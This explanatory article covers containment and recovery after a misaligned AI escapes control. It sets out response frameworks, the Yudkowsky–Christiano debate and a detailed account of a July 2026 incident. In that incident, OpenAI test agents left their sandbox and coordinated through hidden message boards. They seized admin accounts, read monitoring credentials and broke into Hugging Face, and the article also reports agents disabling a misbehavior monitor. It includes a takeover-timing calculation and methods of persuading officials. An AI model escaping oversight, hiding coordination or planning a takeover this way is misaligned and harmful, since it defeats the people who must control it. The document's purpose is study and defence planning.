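# Recovery and containment after a misaligned AI has been deployed

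## What it means to lose control of a deployed AI

Containment and recovery are the part of AI safety concerned with what people can still do after operators lose control of a running AI system with harmful aims. The first options are to switch the system off or return to an earlier version. Authorities could also disconnect computers from networks and electricity, track down copies of the system, or prepare food suppliers and hospitals to keep operating through a long disruption. Researchers have worked far more on preventing such a failure than on planning for its aftermath. Gruetzemacher (2026) noted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the most relevant work had appeared only within the previous year. Authors still define the field's basic terms differently.

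### Models, weights and copies

A general-purpose AI model is a large network of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight, and training adjusts these weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model.

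A copy is one running instance of a model. Many copies can run from the same weights at once, and ending one does not affect the others or the weights file. Developers also save the weights at various points during training, and each saved version is a checkpoint.

Most people use AI through an AI system, which combines one or more models with other software. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built around several models. In an AI agent, the software lets the model make plans, use tools such as a web browser, and work through long tasks with little supervision.

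A deployed AI can run on its developer's computers or on someone else's. Often the weights stay in the developer's data centers, and users send requests over the internet. A shop might build a customer-service chatbot that runs on the shop's own servers but calls a model hosted by the developer. If the developer cuts off the shop's access, the chatbot stops working. The developer can't do this once a customer has the weights. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on a home computer or a rented cloud account. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, used an open source model from the Chinese company Z.ai to defend itself when an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026. Safety restrictions on another lab's model had hampered its response team.

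Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has saved the weights can keep running the model. Theft of a private model's weights would have much the same effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though it cited research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

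### Misaligned, deployed and out of control

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. These aims can arise by accident during training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and skillfully made its way to the old location, because it had learned to reach that place rather than to collect the coin.

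A misaligned AI is not necessarily out of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives will remain controllable. It adds that sufficient safeguards might also keep a system with the wrong objectives under control. Containment matters when the objectives are wrong and the safeguards have failed.

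A deployed AI has been put to work outside testing, either inside a company or for the public. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger as especially acute in internal use, because agents may be able to change the developer's code and computers, and potentially the process that trains and tests them. Trouble can also start before deployment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models that broke into Hugging Face were still under internal evaluation.

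Sources define loss of control differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits it to cases where nobody controls a general-purpose AI system any longer and getting control back would be "extremely costly or impossible". RAND, an American research organization, uses a broader definition. Its report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) includes any situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because this definition doesn't depend on how hard it is to regain control, it could cover a dangerous failure that engineers fix the same afternoon, which would not meet the narrower definition.

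Other definitions set different thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as the point when the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. A bill introduced in 2025 by US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal includes behavior contrary to instructions and the pursuit of unintended goals, which, read literally, covers many everyday malfunctions. At the strict end, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

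Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed these competing definitions and proposed degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity and persistence, with economic impact as a rough proxy. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The scheme doesn't clearly cover the possibility that people survive but never regain control.

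"Extremely costly or impossible" is the most useful wording for studying containment and recovery because it excludes everyday faults and separates cases where a response could succeed, though with terrible harm, from cases where none could. Some writers expect that no response could succeed against the first serious failure. No catastrophic case is on record. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies, covering models up to mid-2025, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence for it exists but comes largely from artificial tests. They did not offer this as an estimate of probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence published before December 2025, held that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. Both judgments concern models older than the ones that got into Hugging Face, so they offer little reassurance now.

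Misuse differs from loss of control because a person remains in command. A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software can decide to stop, and the police can make an arrest. Misuse becomes loss of control when someone deliberately sets an agent loose and can no longer stop it, whatever their motive was. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recognizes deliberate release as a route to loss of control.

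Carlucci and colleagues argue that control is lost inside a company when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes soon enough to prevent serious harm. They count buggy software and routine security lapses only where these plausibly contribute to that condition. An ordinary outage differs from loss of control because operators can still repair, restart or replace the failed service.

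### Containment, neutralization and recovery

Gruetzemacher divides the work after a loss of control into steps, as guides to ordinary computer-security incidents do. Containment stops the system from acting freely or spreading, even if it still exists somewhere. Neutralization removes the contained system so that it does not return when the restrictions end. Recovery repairs the damage from the incident and the response.

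Suppose a misaligned agent is running on rented servers in one data center, and the owner disconnects the building from the internet. Containment has worked, because the agent can no longer reach anything outside. Technicians then erase the servers and reconnect the building, but they overlook a backup disk that holds the agent's weights. A routine restart loads the weights and the agent runs again, so neutralization has failed. Now suppose the technicians do find the disk, and the agent is permanently gone. Neutralization has succeeded, but recovery has failed because a hospital that kept its records in the building has lost a week of test results and cannot reconstruct them.

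According to Gruetzemacher, lifting containment too early brings back the conditions that existed before containment. Recovery can begin while the system is only contained, though it will be slower and more painful. But the harm from a disconnected network or a power grid that has been shut down grows with every day spent searching for remaining copies, which creates pressure to lift containment sooner.

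The framework leaves out detection (noticing an incident) and verification (confirming what it is). This is a large omission because every later step depends on them. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with limited checking by outsiders.

### Adversarial and accidental incidents

Gruetzemacher's taxonomy first divides loss of control, narrowly defined, into cases where regaining control is impossible and cases where it is extremely costly. No response plan will help in the impossible cases, so the only useful work is to prevent them. The taxonomy then divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial and accidental incidents.

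In an adversarial incident, an AI system works against human control and adapts to what responders do. An accidental incident arises from how systems and institutions interact, without an AI opposing human control. For example, many AI systems might respond to one another faster than people can supervise them, or a society might depend on AI for so long that its people lose the skills to manage without it.

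Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers for accidental incidents. These are automatic cut-offs that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a sharp fall or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave the safe range. They separate things that have become too tightly connected, and a breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. Adversarial incidents call for escalating measures, an idea borrowed from nuclear strategy. Officials authorize each step deliberately, at higher levels of government as the steps become more severe, and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. Engineers could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, while escalation needs legal authority on the scale of national security.

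The pairing is sensible but leaves difficult cases. One of Gruetzemacher's accidental scenarios is "slow capture", in which institutions lose control over years as human skills decline, and a breaker that trips on sudden change may never trip. Responders may also mistake an adversarial incident for an accidental one, in which case a breaker designed for quick reset would restore the system's access. Gruetzemacher concedes that the framework does not explain how to tell the two kinds apart when an incident is first detected.

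Three classes, numbered 0 to 2, then match the response to the severity of the incident.

| Class | Reach of the response | Escalating measures (adversarial) | Circuit breakers (accidental) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Closer monitoring; isolation of particular systems; a defensive AI | Automatic kill switches; sealed-off computing environments; mandatory human approval |
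| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks; denying compute; coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; dividing national networks; emergency controls on compute |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down electricity and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries; separating infrastructure across borders |

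Gruetzemacher reasons that an AI that has got beyond one data center has most likely spread widely, so going from class 0 to class 1 probably means closing many data centers rather than two or three. Class 2 measures would interrupt medical care, food and water, likely for billions of people, and Gruetzemacher would reserve them for when humanity is about to lose control of its own future.

Under the rule for choosing among the classes, a measure is warranted when the expected damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measure itself would do. Somani and colleagues had found that companies' safety frameworks contained no clear threshold for an emergency response, and this rule begins to supply one. As stated, though, the rule assumes that the measure will work. Let *D* be the damage still to come, *C* the damage the measure would cause, and *p* the chance that it stops the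 incident. If failure means suffering both *C* and *D*, the measure is worth taking only when *p* × *D* is at least *C*. A network shutdown with even odds of success is therefore worth ordering only if the damage still to come is at least twice what the shutdown would cause. Officials would have to estimate all three numbers while the incident was still unfolding. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before any class 2 measure and admits that reaching it may take time.

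### Where the copies are

How much of this is feasible depends heavily on where the system is running, and three situations cover the range.

In the most favorable case, the system runs only on hardware its developer controls. The developer has the weights, the servers and the power switch, and can use them without anyone else's permission. Most class 0 measures are meant for this case. It is hard to know, though, that the list of machines is complete and that no copy of the system has left them.

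Regaining control is harder when copies run elsewhere on identifiable hardware, such as a customer's servers or a rented cloud account. Someone can still switch them off, but that person may work for another company or live under another government, and must be found and then persuaded or compelled. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window" in which a capable system has just become independent but still depends on a few computers that investigators can locate. Delay favors the system, which may use the time to set up reserves.

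In the worst situation, copies are spread worldwide across cloud services and privately owned devices, and nobody has a full list of them. The copies need not be very capable. Gruetzemacher gives the example of a "swarm" of modestly capable agents that replicate themselves and together are very hard to eradicate. An open-weight model's file is already scattered in this way before anything goes wrong, although it does nothing until a person or program runs it.

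## The argument that the first failure is final

Containment plans assume that people would still be able to carry them out after a misaligned AI has been deployed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer, argues that they would not. He set out his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of ways in which AI could kill everyone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares later made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Gruetzemacher cites that book as an example of the belief that such an incident is unmanageable, and blames this belief for the shortage of research on how to respond.

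The argument has four premises:

1. A capable misaligned AI behaves well until it can win.
2. It then acts faster than people can respond.
3. Nobody can undo its victory.
4. People therefore learn nothing from the failure, because they never get to try again.

If all four are true, a containment plan is useless, because weak systems cause no trouble and nobody can stop strong ones.

Yudkowsky thinks researchers would manage to align a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries about the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI intelligent enough to kill everybody if it is misaligned. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's online supplement, which divides the problem into Before and After. Developers have to align the AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and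 the alignment must still hold under the new conditions once it is that powerful.

### Would it wait?

An AI that tries to seize control too early gives its developers a chance to stop and retrain it. If it understands this, it has a reason to behave well until it expects to succeed. *AGI Ruin* adds that developers can't tell whether an AI is doing this by watching it, because a system that understands its situation can choose what to show them, including how intelligent it seems. Some of this ability already exists. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine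 governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

Christiano had disputed part of the story that a misaligned AI would wait before acting four years earlier, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list. He expects training to weed out the AIs Yudkowsky often imagines, which conceal their abilities while they wait, because developers constantly train their models to produce impressive results. People should therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can design molecular machinery. This is a good reason to expect warning about an AI's abilities, but a much weaker reason to expect warning about its aims, since a system could do its best work on every task and still intend to take over later.

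Waiting is also risky for the AI, because developers replace their models often. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might strike anyway, if it expects more powerful AIs to follow and sees no better opportunity ahead. Let *p* be its chance of winning now, *r* its chance of still running at some later date, and *s* its chance of winning then if it is still running. If winning is all it cares about, it does better to strike now whenever *p* is greater than *r* × *s*. Suppose it has only a 10% chance of still running next year, but would then have a 95% chance of winning. Waiting gives it a 9.5% chance of winning overall, slightly less than the 10% it has today.

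An AI that gambles on a takeover and fails could do great damage and still leave people able to respond. Only an AI that judges its chances accurately and doesn't expect its developers to replace it soon is likely to behave well until it can win. The models that broke into Hugging Face caused harm while people could still stop them, although a break-in during testing is little evidence of how an AI planning a takeover would behave. The essay also cautions that an early warning would not make the later situation safe, because an AI that is 95% confident it can win is still something new, whatever weaker AIs did before it.

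### Would people have time to respond?

Yudkowsky's example of how fast an AI can learn is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. After about a day of playing against itself, it had surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go. But Go is a favorable case for fast learning, because AlphaZero could play its games inside a computer and get each result immediately, while an AI that needs laboratory results or factory parts has to wait for them.

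*AGI Ruin* also predicts that AI abilities will jump suddenly, breaking many safeguards at about the same time. It draws a comparison with human evolution, in which natural selection had favored people who left more descendants, but human technology then advanced very quickly by evolutionary standards and people invented contraception. Christiano thinks the analogy is weak because developers can deliberately shape how an AI learns, which is closer to how breeders shape animals. He expects AI systems to get better at AI research gradually, much as human researchers make progress, and calls Yudkowsky's confidence in sharp jumps excessive.

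Gradual progress can still be fast. In the same 2022 essay, Christiano wrote that AI would probably go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, possibly months. He also accepted that a catastrophe could look like an abrupt "coup" that left people little opportunity to resist. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless developers slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano puts the chance of an actual takeover in the next year at about 10%. The second figure is lower partly because an AI with the power to take over might not try.

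A response can work only if the window between the first detectable sign and the point of no return is longer than people need to notice, decide and act. Nobody knows how long that window would be. One reader commenting on *The Problem*, an online essay about the danger from superintelligence, guessed that three years of working with near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely, but admitted that a period that long makes the analysis much more complicated. Copies of an AI can also spread faster than officials can meet, so some incidents would be too fast for people to react to even if AI development as a whole were slow.

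### Could anyone undo a takeover?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead great enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. An AI that had this lead and used it would have won permanently. The disagreement is about how hard such an advantage is to get.

Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent system with a moderately good connection to the outside world could easily become independent of human infrastructure. His usual example is microscopic machinery that copies itself, which the AI designs and an unwitting person helps to build. After that, shutting down data centers would achieve nothing.

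Christiano agrees that if an incredibly powerful misaligned AI were running on a server farm somewhere, there would be very little chance of people keeping meaningful control of their future. But he finds it unlikely that the first sign of trouble would be an AI with molecular machinery. He argues that by the time one AI could overpower everyone that way, other AIs would either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have transformed human research, giving people much better tools for defending themselves. The first outcome is not reassuring, but a less capable attacker may be easier to stop.

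Until it can maintain itself, a rogue AI also depends on infrastructure that people run. Gruetzemacher lists data centers, networks, robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. An AI needs all five to operate worldwide, though some might be enough to survive in one region. If it crippled the electricity supply to weaken human resistance, it would cripple itself too, unless it had already built a replacement. So an AI could seize a great deal of control and still be vulnerable until it had the robots and factories to operate without people.

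Humanity could permanently lose control of AI without going extinct. Gruetzemacher notes that the cases where regaining control is impossible range from human marginalization to much worse, but all are locked in indefinitely.

### What a superintelligence could not do

In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), RAND researchers Edward Geist and Alvin Moon set out to identify things that no superintelligence could do. Gruetzemacher concludes from their work that defenders don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if they can rely on physical and mathematical constraints that it can't get around.

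*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might progress to superintelligence, lists several such constraints:

- No information travels faster than light.
- Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, the smallest unit of data. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
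- Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps how much information fits in a finite space with finite energy.
- Nobody can measure the world completely or with perfect precision, which limits how well anyone can predict or control it.

Most of these physical limits are too loose to protect anybody. A light signal could travel halfway around the Earth in about 67 milliseconds, before an official could read one word of an alert. Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, so an AI could become far more efficient without coming near it.

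Complexity theory may place little practical limit on what an AI can do. It studies how the work needed to solve a type of problem grows with the size of the problem, and for some types the work soon exceeds what any computer could do. But *From AGI to ASI* points out that these limits often apply to the worst case, and that approximate solutions often need far less computing. An attacker, for example, doesn't need the best possible plan. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory sets no practical bound on AI, because its results mainly concern methods that must solve every case.

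The argument from the limits on prediction has a similar weakness. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* observes that a superintelligence would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, a summary of their 2025 RAND report, propose a systematic way to build defenses around limits on what an AI can do. They start with "primitives", building blocks whose security rests on physics or mathematics. Protocols specify how the blocks work together, practices keep the result usable for people, and a threat model states exactly what the attacker can do. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Alice and Bob add defenses as the assumed capabilities of AIvan increase, from finding stored keys to discovering new physics. They take their keys offline,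 shield their equipment against stray radio signals, and switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

Their last defense is a one-time pad. Alice writes her message as a string of zeros and ones and takes a key, an equally long string of random bits that only she and Bob have. Wherever the key has a one, she flips the matching bit of the message. Bob flips those bits back with the same key, which they never reuse. Each bit of the key is equally likely to be zero or one, so every message of that length could have produced the text that AIvan intercepts. If *M* is the message and *C* the intercepted text, then P(*M* = *m* | *C* = *c*) = P(*M* = *m*), which means that AIvan's best guess about the message is the same after reading the text as it was before.

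Even a superintelligence would learn nothing about the content of a message encrypted with a one-time pad, because the ciphertext contains no information about it. *AGI Ruin* contains a compatible principle, that one bit of new information can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, though Yudkowsky stresses how much a superintelligence could learn within that limit.

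But the pad protects the message only in transit. AIvan could still steal the key or trick Bob into revealing the message's contents. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call the whole approach a hypothesis that still needs formal work and testing, and they don't promise perfect protection. They expect each layer of defense to make the attacker use up time, computing power or energy and to raise the chance of detection, giving people longer to respond.

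### What it could do through people

Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a "side channel", a route around a security system. They think an AI that had to rely on persuasion would face uncertainty and would likely be detected. They also think defenders could make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve an action or by splitting a secret among them.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one official. Requiring three officials to agree before a system opens cuts its chance from 10% to 0.1³, or one in a thousand, if they decide independently. If the AI tries a thousand sites with the same rule, its chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But it would also have failed at almost all the others, and somebody would probably have raised the alarm. The bigger weakness is assuming that the officials decide independently, because one convincing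 fake emergency order could fool all three at once.

Yudkowsky expects far worse odds. A person might hold a superintelligence to a draw at tic-tac-toe, which has few possibilities. But human minds are complicated and poorly understood, so he expects people to lose a contest over them, by means they would not understand even if they saw the whole strategy. Christiano replied that AI might become superhuman at research and at persuasion around the same time, and that either could come first. He leaned weakly toward research, partly because developers mainly train AI for it. Both men were predicting the abilities of systems that did not yet exist, so a security engineer can't use either view to work out how many signatures would be enough.

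An AI could also target people other than its gatekeepers. Gibbs reports that Christiano, speaking in Toronto, described an AI that recruits human allies and plays people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut such a system down, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble. Requiring three engineers to approve a restart doesn't help if the country can't agree on whether there is an emergency.

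Critics have also questioned whether hardening (making systems more resistant to attack) is feasible on the necessary scale. Human attackers have already beaten several of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for example, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site whose control computers had no internet connection. Protecting a whole society's weapons, laboratories, water, food and vehicles is also a much larger job than protecting one message. The work could take years, which people would not have if AI improved quickly, and governments that doubt the danger have little reason to fund the work. Even if the work were finished, an AI that invented a new technology might get past defenses designed for existing ones.

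Gruetzemacher, who favors hardening, concedes much of this. Hardening would take significant resources, it isn't clear which organization could manage it, and many measures might achieve little unless countries adopted them worldwide. The case for hardening is therefore much stronger against moderately capable systems than against the superintelligence described in *AGI Ruin*. Closing the easiest routes could stop a moderately capable system even if a superintelligence found another way.

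### Would there be nothing to learn?

Christiano's best-known objection is that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano agrees with the first, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the second, that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers have small-scale models of alignment failures to study, and standards for understanding AI's inner workings that they can't yet meet but can work toward.

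Yudkowsky is pessimistic because he thinks many problems, such as an AI deceiving its developers, won't appear in weak systems. He reasons that if deception appears about as early as the typical alignment problem of superintelligence, about half of those problems will first appear after deception does, when developers can no longer trust what they observe. Researchers can stage a takeover opportunity in a laboratory and train an AI not to use it, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce a shallow fix that breaks in a superintelligence.

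Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance too. He argues that they can study the other problems once they have solved it, and that if they fail to solve it, those problems hardly matter because everyone dies anyway. He also sees no need for one large jump from safe systems to dangerous ones, since developers can keep training for alignment as intelligence gradually increases.

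This is a strong reply to the claim that nothing can be learned, but it doesn't show that anyone will use what is learned. Christiano himself points out that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late. In his view, this makes the scientific problem only somewhat harder and the institutional problem vastly harder.

He is not an optimist either. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened the 2026 lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said the previous three to six months had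 brought roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something really bad happened. In the interview with Patel, he gave no current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves while they are rapidly improving.

On this evidence, people can learn plenty before the critical try, but they are short of time and willingness to act on it. A contained failure would add lessons that no laboratory can supply, such as how long officials took to act and which copies of the AI they missed. People could still draw the wrong lessons. *AGI Ruin* warns that a problem suppressed by a first patch may return at a higher level of intelligence.

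### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control permanently without any AI attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes, but it weakens as AI takes over more of the work. The effects can reinforce each other, because people who grow rich from automation can use their money to shape politics and culture in its favor.

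Suppose a city hands its hospital schedules, electricity grid and food deliveries to AI systems. In the first year, switching them off would cause a week of delays. Twenty years later, the staff who knew the old methods have retired, the paper records are gone, and switching the systems off would leave people hungry. Each step saved money, and no one ever voted to give up control. The city might now keep the systems running even if they were doing serious harm, because switching them off would do more.

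No AI in this scenario has to deceive anyone or move quickly, and there may be no single event that counts as the first failure. Encryption and extra signatures don't help, because the people with authority gave the systems access. Containment would have no attacker to isolate. Gruetzemacher adds that people might become unable to decide collectively to shut the systems off.

It is harder to show that this kind of loss is final. A government that still had real authority could retrain workers and rebuild manual systems over several years, if voters accepted the expense. The loss becomes permanent when the people who would want this rebuilding no longer have the power to insist on it. They may not notice losing that power, because the services could still be working well.

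### How many failures are final?

The argument establishes that some failures are final. No recovery plan will help if an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it against people, or once a society has lost the power to choose differently. But people might be able to recover if an AI strikes too early or still depends on power stations they control. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many possible failures are recoverable.

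The threshold beyond which control can't be regained depends on the world as well as on the AI. The same system might defeat a country whose power stations anyone can restart remotely and fail against one where engineers have to turn a key. Gruetzemacher proposes identifying the cases where regaining control would be impossible and removing the conditions that make them so, starting with the easiest. Success would make recovery possible in those cases, but the failure would still be extremely destructive and could cause enormous loss of life.

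Surviving one failure would not end the danger, because containing the first system would not stop other developers from building their own. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to as well.

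## Shutting the system down

When a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can shut it down by ending every running copy and preventing new ones from starting. This does less damage to everyone else than cutting off networks or electricity, so a developer would normally try it first.

Shutting down a deployed AI system takes several steps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that a company can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers at once. The developer has to notice the problem, decide to act, stop the running copies, revoke their credentials, lock the weights and check for anything left behind. A mistake at any of these steps can leave the system running or let it come back.

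### How a shutdown works

Noticing misbehavior depends mostly on automated monitors, because agents produce far more activity than people can read. Ordinary security software looks for strange logins and network traffic. Other monitors use one AI to read another's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Monitors can fail, and agents may tamper with them. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, reported a case of tampering in October.

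Somebody then has to decide whether the alarm is serious enough to stop work. An engineer on weekend duty may see the alert first but lack the authority to halt an expensive training run, while the senior manager who can halt it hears about the problem later and knows fewer of the details.

A false alarm wastes computing time and delays research. If the model is a public product, stopping it also cuts off customers, some of whom will have no plan for losing the service. Suppose pausing an internal test would waste $100,000, while a break-in at another company would cost $20 million. If the pause is sure to prevent the break-in, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1 in 200. But if every alarm had only about a 1 in 200 chance of being real, 199 out of 200 would be false, and engineers who had interrupted their work for dozens of them might start to ignore the next.

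Stopping the copies requires both cancelling running jobs and blocking new ones, because data centers often restart interrupted jobs automatically.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and digital tokens that let a program into other systems. An agent may have copied them somewhere another agent or an outsider can find them, so they remain dangerous after the agent has stopped. Revoking a credential makes every copy useless.

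The developer then moves the weights to storage that few people can open, so that no employee or automated job loads the model again by accident. It has to do the same with every suspect checkpoint and any other model trained from this one, though it may still want to restore an earlier version that it trusts. Investigators will need the files to study what went wrong, which is a reason not to delete them.

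The search for what agents left behind has no clear end point, because they may have created user accounts, left programs running or stored keys in unexpected places. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents and was spending $500,000 a day on an investigation covering 50 petabytes of data.

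### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI had to go through all of these steps in July 2026. It was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents running on two models got out of the test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The copies being tested were not serving the public.

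According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. The team had also seen an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work alone left notes for one another.

On June 27 a security monitor raised an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that its agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised against stopping the test, and it continued.

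A week later, the agents overloaded a shared internal software service, which stopped working. Responders investigated on July 5 and found an unauthorized account and other signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. The responders took the service offline, preserved its stored data and revoked the agents' credentials. They also blocked the weakness they had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders of incident detection and response did not yet understand that the agents had been working together. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by the end of the next day agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

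The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face stopped them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last action at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the company's security team had cut network access. The attack had already weakened by then, partly because many of the agents' test runs had ended. OpenAI did nothing to stop the attack because it did not know the attack was happening.

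Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitor alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring software. Agents running on a different internal model also regained administrator access that day, using keys that earlier agents had left behind.

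In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Responders also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, the company confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation of the same incident. It had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI before this call, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026).

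OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down and that the family's weights were locked. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On July 29, someone found one more checkpoint from the family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

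### Why the shutdown came late

The shutdown worked, but it began 22 days after the June alert. Responders stopped the tests, had blocked all new ones by July 20, and reported three days later that a whole family of models had been shut down. OpenAI had interrupted its tests in early July but restarted them. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, the staff on call had let the test continue. If OpenAI had stopped its tests then, or kept them stopped after July 5 until it understood what the agents had been doing, it could probably have prevented the attack.

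Nobody had put the signs together. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know how much it mattered. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' behavior also did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. The company often runs several tests at once, and people familiar with its practices told Reuters that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, which may have made it harder to reach the right people. OpenAI accepted in its public summary that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

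This was also a fairly easy shutdown, because OpenAI controlled the computers the models ran on and the agents were mainly trying to get a better score on their test. Some models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, and an agent determined to keep running would have had more than five hours on July 19 to prepare. Even without such resistance, OpenAI took six days to find the checkpoint that was still running after it had reported the family shut down.

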